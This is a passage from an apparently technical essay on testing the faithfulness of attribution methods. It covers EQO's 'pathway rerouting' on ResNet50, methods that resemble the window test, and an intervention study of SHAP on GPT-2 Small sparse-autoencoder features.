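1. Run the network on the intact image and set one channel to zero at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the predicted class's probability most.
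2. Stop when the probability has fallen below half its original value.
3. Keep those channels at zero and recompute the insertion curve.
4. Divide the new insertion area by the old one.

A ratio near 1 means that the ranking hardly needs the channels that supported the original prediction. These are the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet:

| Method | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | Share of insertion area kept |
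|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |

EQO has by far the best insertion area and keeps 82% of it when the important channels are zeroed. Zeroing the same number of random channels hardly affected any method. Zhang and McMillan call EQO's behavior pathway rerouting, meaning that the pixels it chooses produce the right class through detectors that the model didn't rely on for the intact image. In another test, they started from a black image, and EQO still made ResNet50 predict the requested class 97.1% of the time.

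The proposed remedy, ClipGrad, blocks any step in the search that would push an internal activation further from its value on the intact image. It cut the success rate on black images to 0.1% and brought the other figures into the normal range. But the insertion area stayed slightly above Grad-CAM's.

Whether EQO's ranking is unfaithful depends on the definition. The pixels it picks do produce the output, so someone who cares only about the relation between input and output might accept it. The ranking is unfaithful under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, which concerns the model's reasoning process. But there is some reason to doubt it even from the output alone, because EQO has the worst deletion area in the table. Removing its top pixels from an intact image lowers the output less than removing Grad-CAM's.

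In the window test, rerouting would be most likely to affect the sufficiency curve. Five words kept on their own might produce a diagnosis through internal features that the full note never activated. Rerouting should be less likely to affect a comprehensiveness curve, because that curve starts from the full note.

Setting channels to zero can put a network into an unnatural state, and no set ratio marks where a ranking becomes unfaithful. On a vision transformer, a similar test that masked image patches gave 0.453 for EQO and 0.467 for an established method, too small a difference to distinguish them. The experiments used only image classifiers. The established methods in the main comparison lost more than half their insertion area on both networks, so rerouting shows little sign of being a serious problem for methods that don't optimize the score.

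### Methods that resemble the test

A method can also have an advantage because it works the way the test does. Sarpong and Commey mention an extreme case, a metric that checks whether the attributions add up to the change in output. Methods designed to have this property pass automatically.

A ranking can be built to pass the window test just as easily. An analyst can remove each feature from a note separately, measure the change in the model's output and sort the features by that change. If the test then uses one-feature windows and the same replacement value, the comprehensiveness curve for that note falls at every step, whatever the model. For 250 features, this takes 251 model calls. With wider windows, the curve is no longer guaranteed to fall at every step, as the first ranking of Shanklin and colleagues' four features shows.

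The reply is that if a feature's contribution means the effect of removing it, the test is correct, not biased, to favour the method that measures that effect. I find this convincing under that definition, but it changes the purpose of the test.

If a feature's contribution is defined as the effect of removing it, the test checks how closely a method approximates that effect. A method such as integrated gradients is worth testing because it may come close with less computation. A good curve does not show that the ranking is right under another definition of contribution, such as the Shapley value.

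The reply also doesn't cover mistakes that the method and the test share. If black patches on a brain scan push the model's prediction towards "healthy", a method that blacks out patches will count that push as importance, and a test that also uses black patches will confirm the resulting ranking. Using a different replacement value in the test would expose the problem, but a correct ranking can also fail after such a change, as in the example of "sepsis" and "daily".

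In the clinical comparison, the resemblance probably mattered little, since Gradient SHAP, which works from gradients, practically tied with feature permutation.

### Intervening on a language model's internal features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested rankings against an outcome that the attribution methods did not use. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and a sparse autoencoder, which splits the activity in one layer into 32,768 features, most of which are inactive on any given text. They trained two small classifiers, or probes, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. One was linear and the other was a small neural network. SHAP and other methods then scored each feature's contribution to the probe's output.

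For the test, they turned up one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how far its next-word prediction shifted toward "wonderful" or "awful". The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and these shifts over 116 features, first for the size of the shift and then for its direction. The q-values are p-values corrected for multiple testing with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

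| Probe | Score | Size of shift | Direction of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256 (q = 0.011) | −0.054 (q = 0.563) |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.096 (q = 0.487) | 0.410 (q < 0.0001) |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279 (q = 0.009) | −0.157 (q = 0.162) |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278 (q = 0.009) | −0.046 (q = 0.862) |
| Neural network | Gradient × input | 0.197 (q = 0.080) | −0.031 (q = 0.862) |

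Xie and Al-Moubayed count four of eight tests as significant for the linear probe and two of seven for the neural network. But three of the four significant results for the linear probe are the same result, because SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input give identical scores on a linear probe. That leaves two significant results out of four distinct tests. The correlations for size are also modest. At a correlation of 0.26, the feature with the higher score has the larger effect in only about 59% of pairs, if the relationship is roughly normal.

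The failure to predict direction may come from how the scores were averaged. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its average in the test sentences and its average in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same reviews, so this difference is mostly sampling error, and its sign is close to arbitrary. The probe weights don't have this problem and predicted direction best. SHAP values for single sentences also predicted direction better than the averages did.

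Xie and Al-Moubayed then repeated the analysis on ten random draws of 20 features, and none of the 150 tests was significant after correction for multiple testing. With only 20 features, though, chance alone gives correlations with a standard deviation of 0.23, so a test would rarely detect a true correlation of 0.26. For SHAP on the linear probe, the correlation averaged 0.264 across the ten draws, close to the result for all 116 features.

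Another reason for weak correlations is that SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions changed GPT-2. A feature can help predict sentiment without affecting which word GPT-2 produces next. SHAP may therefore have ranked the features correctly for the probe and still failed this test.

The three attribution methods agreed with one another much more than with the intervention results. On the neural network probe, the correlations between the methods' scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them identifies the features that drive the language model.

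The study also includes a test where the correct answer is known. In 100 pairs of sentences, the two versions differed only by an added phrase, such as "it was" followed by a sentiment word. In another 100 pairs, they differed only by a deleted sentiment word. SHAP was supposed to identify the features whose activity changed between the two versions. It scored such a feature above a random other feature 79% of the time for added words, but only 52% for deleted ones, where chance is 50%. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Position could also explain part of the gap, since they read the features only at the end of each sentence, where the added words were, while the deleted words could be anywhere.
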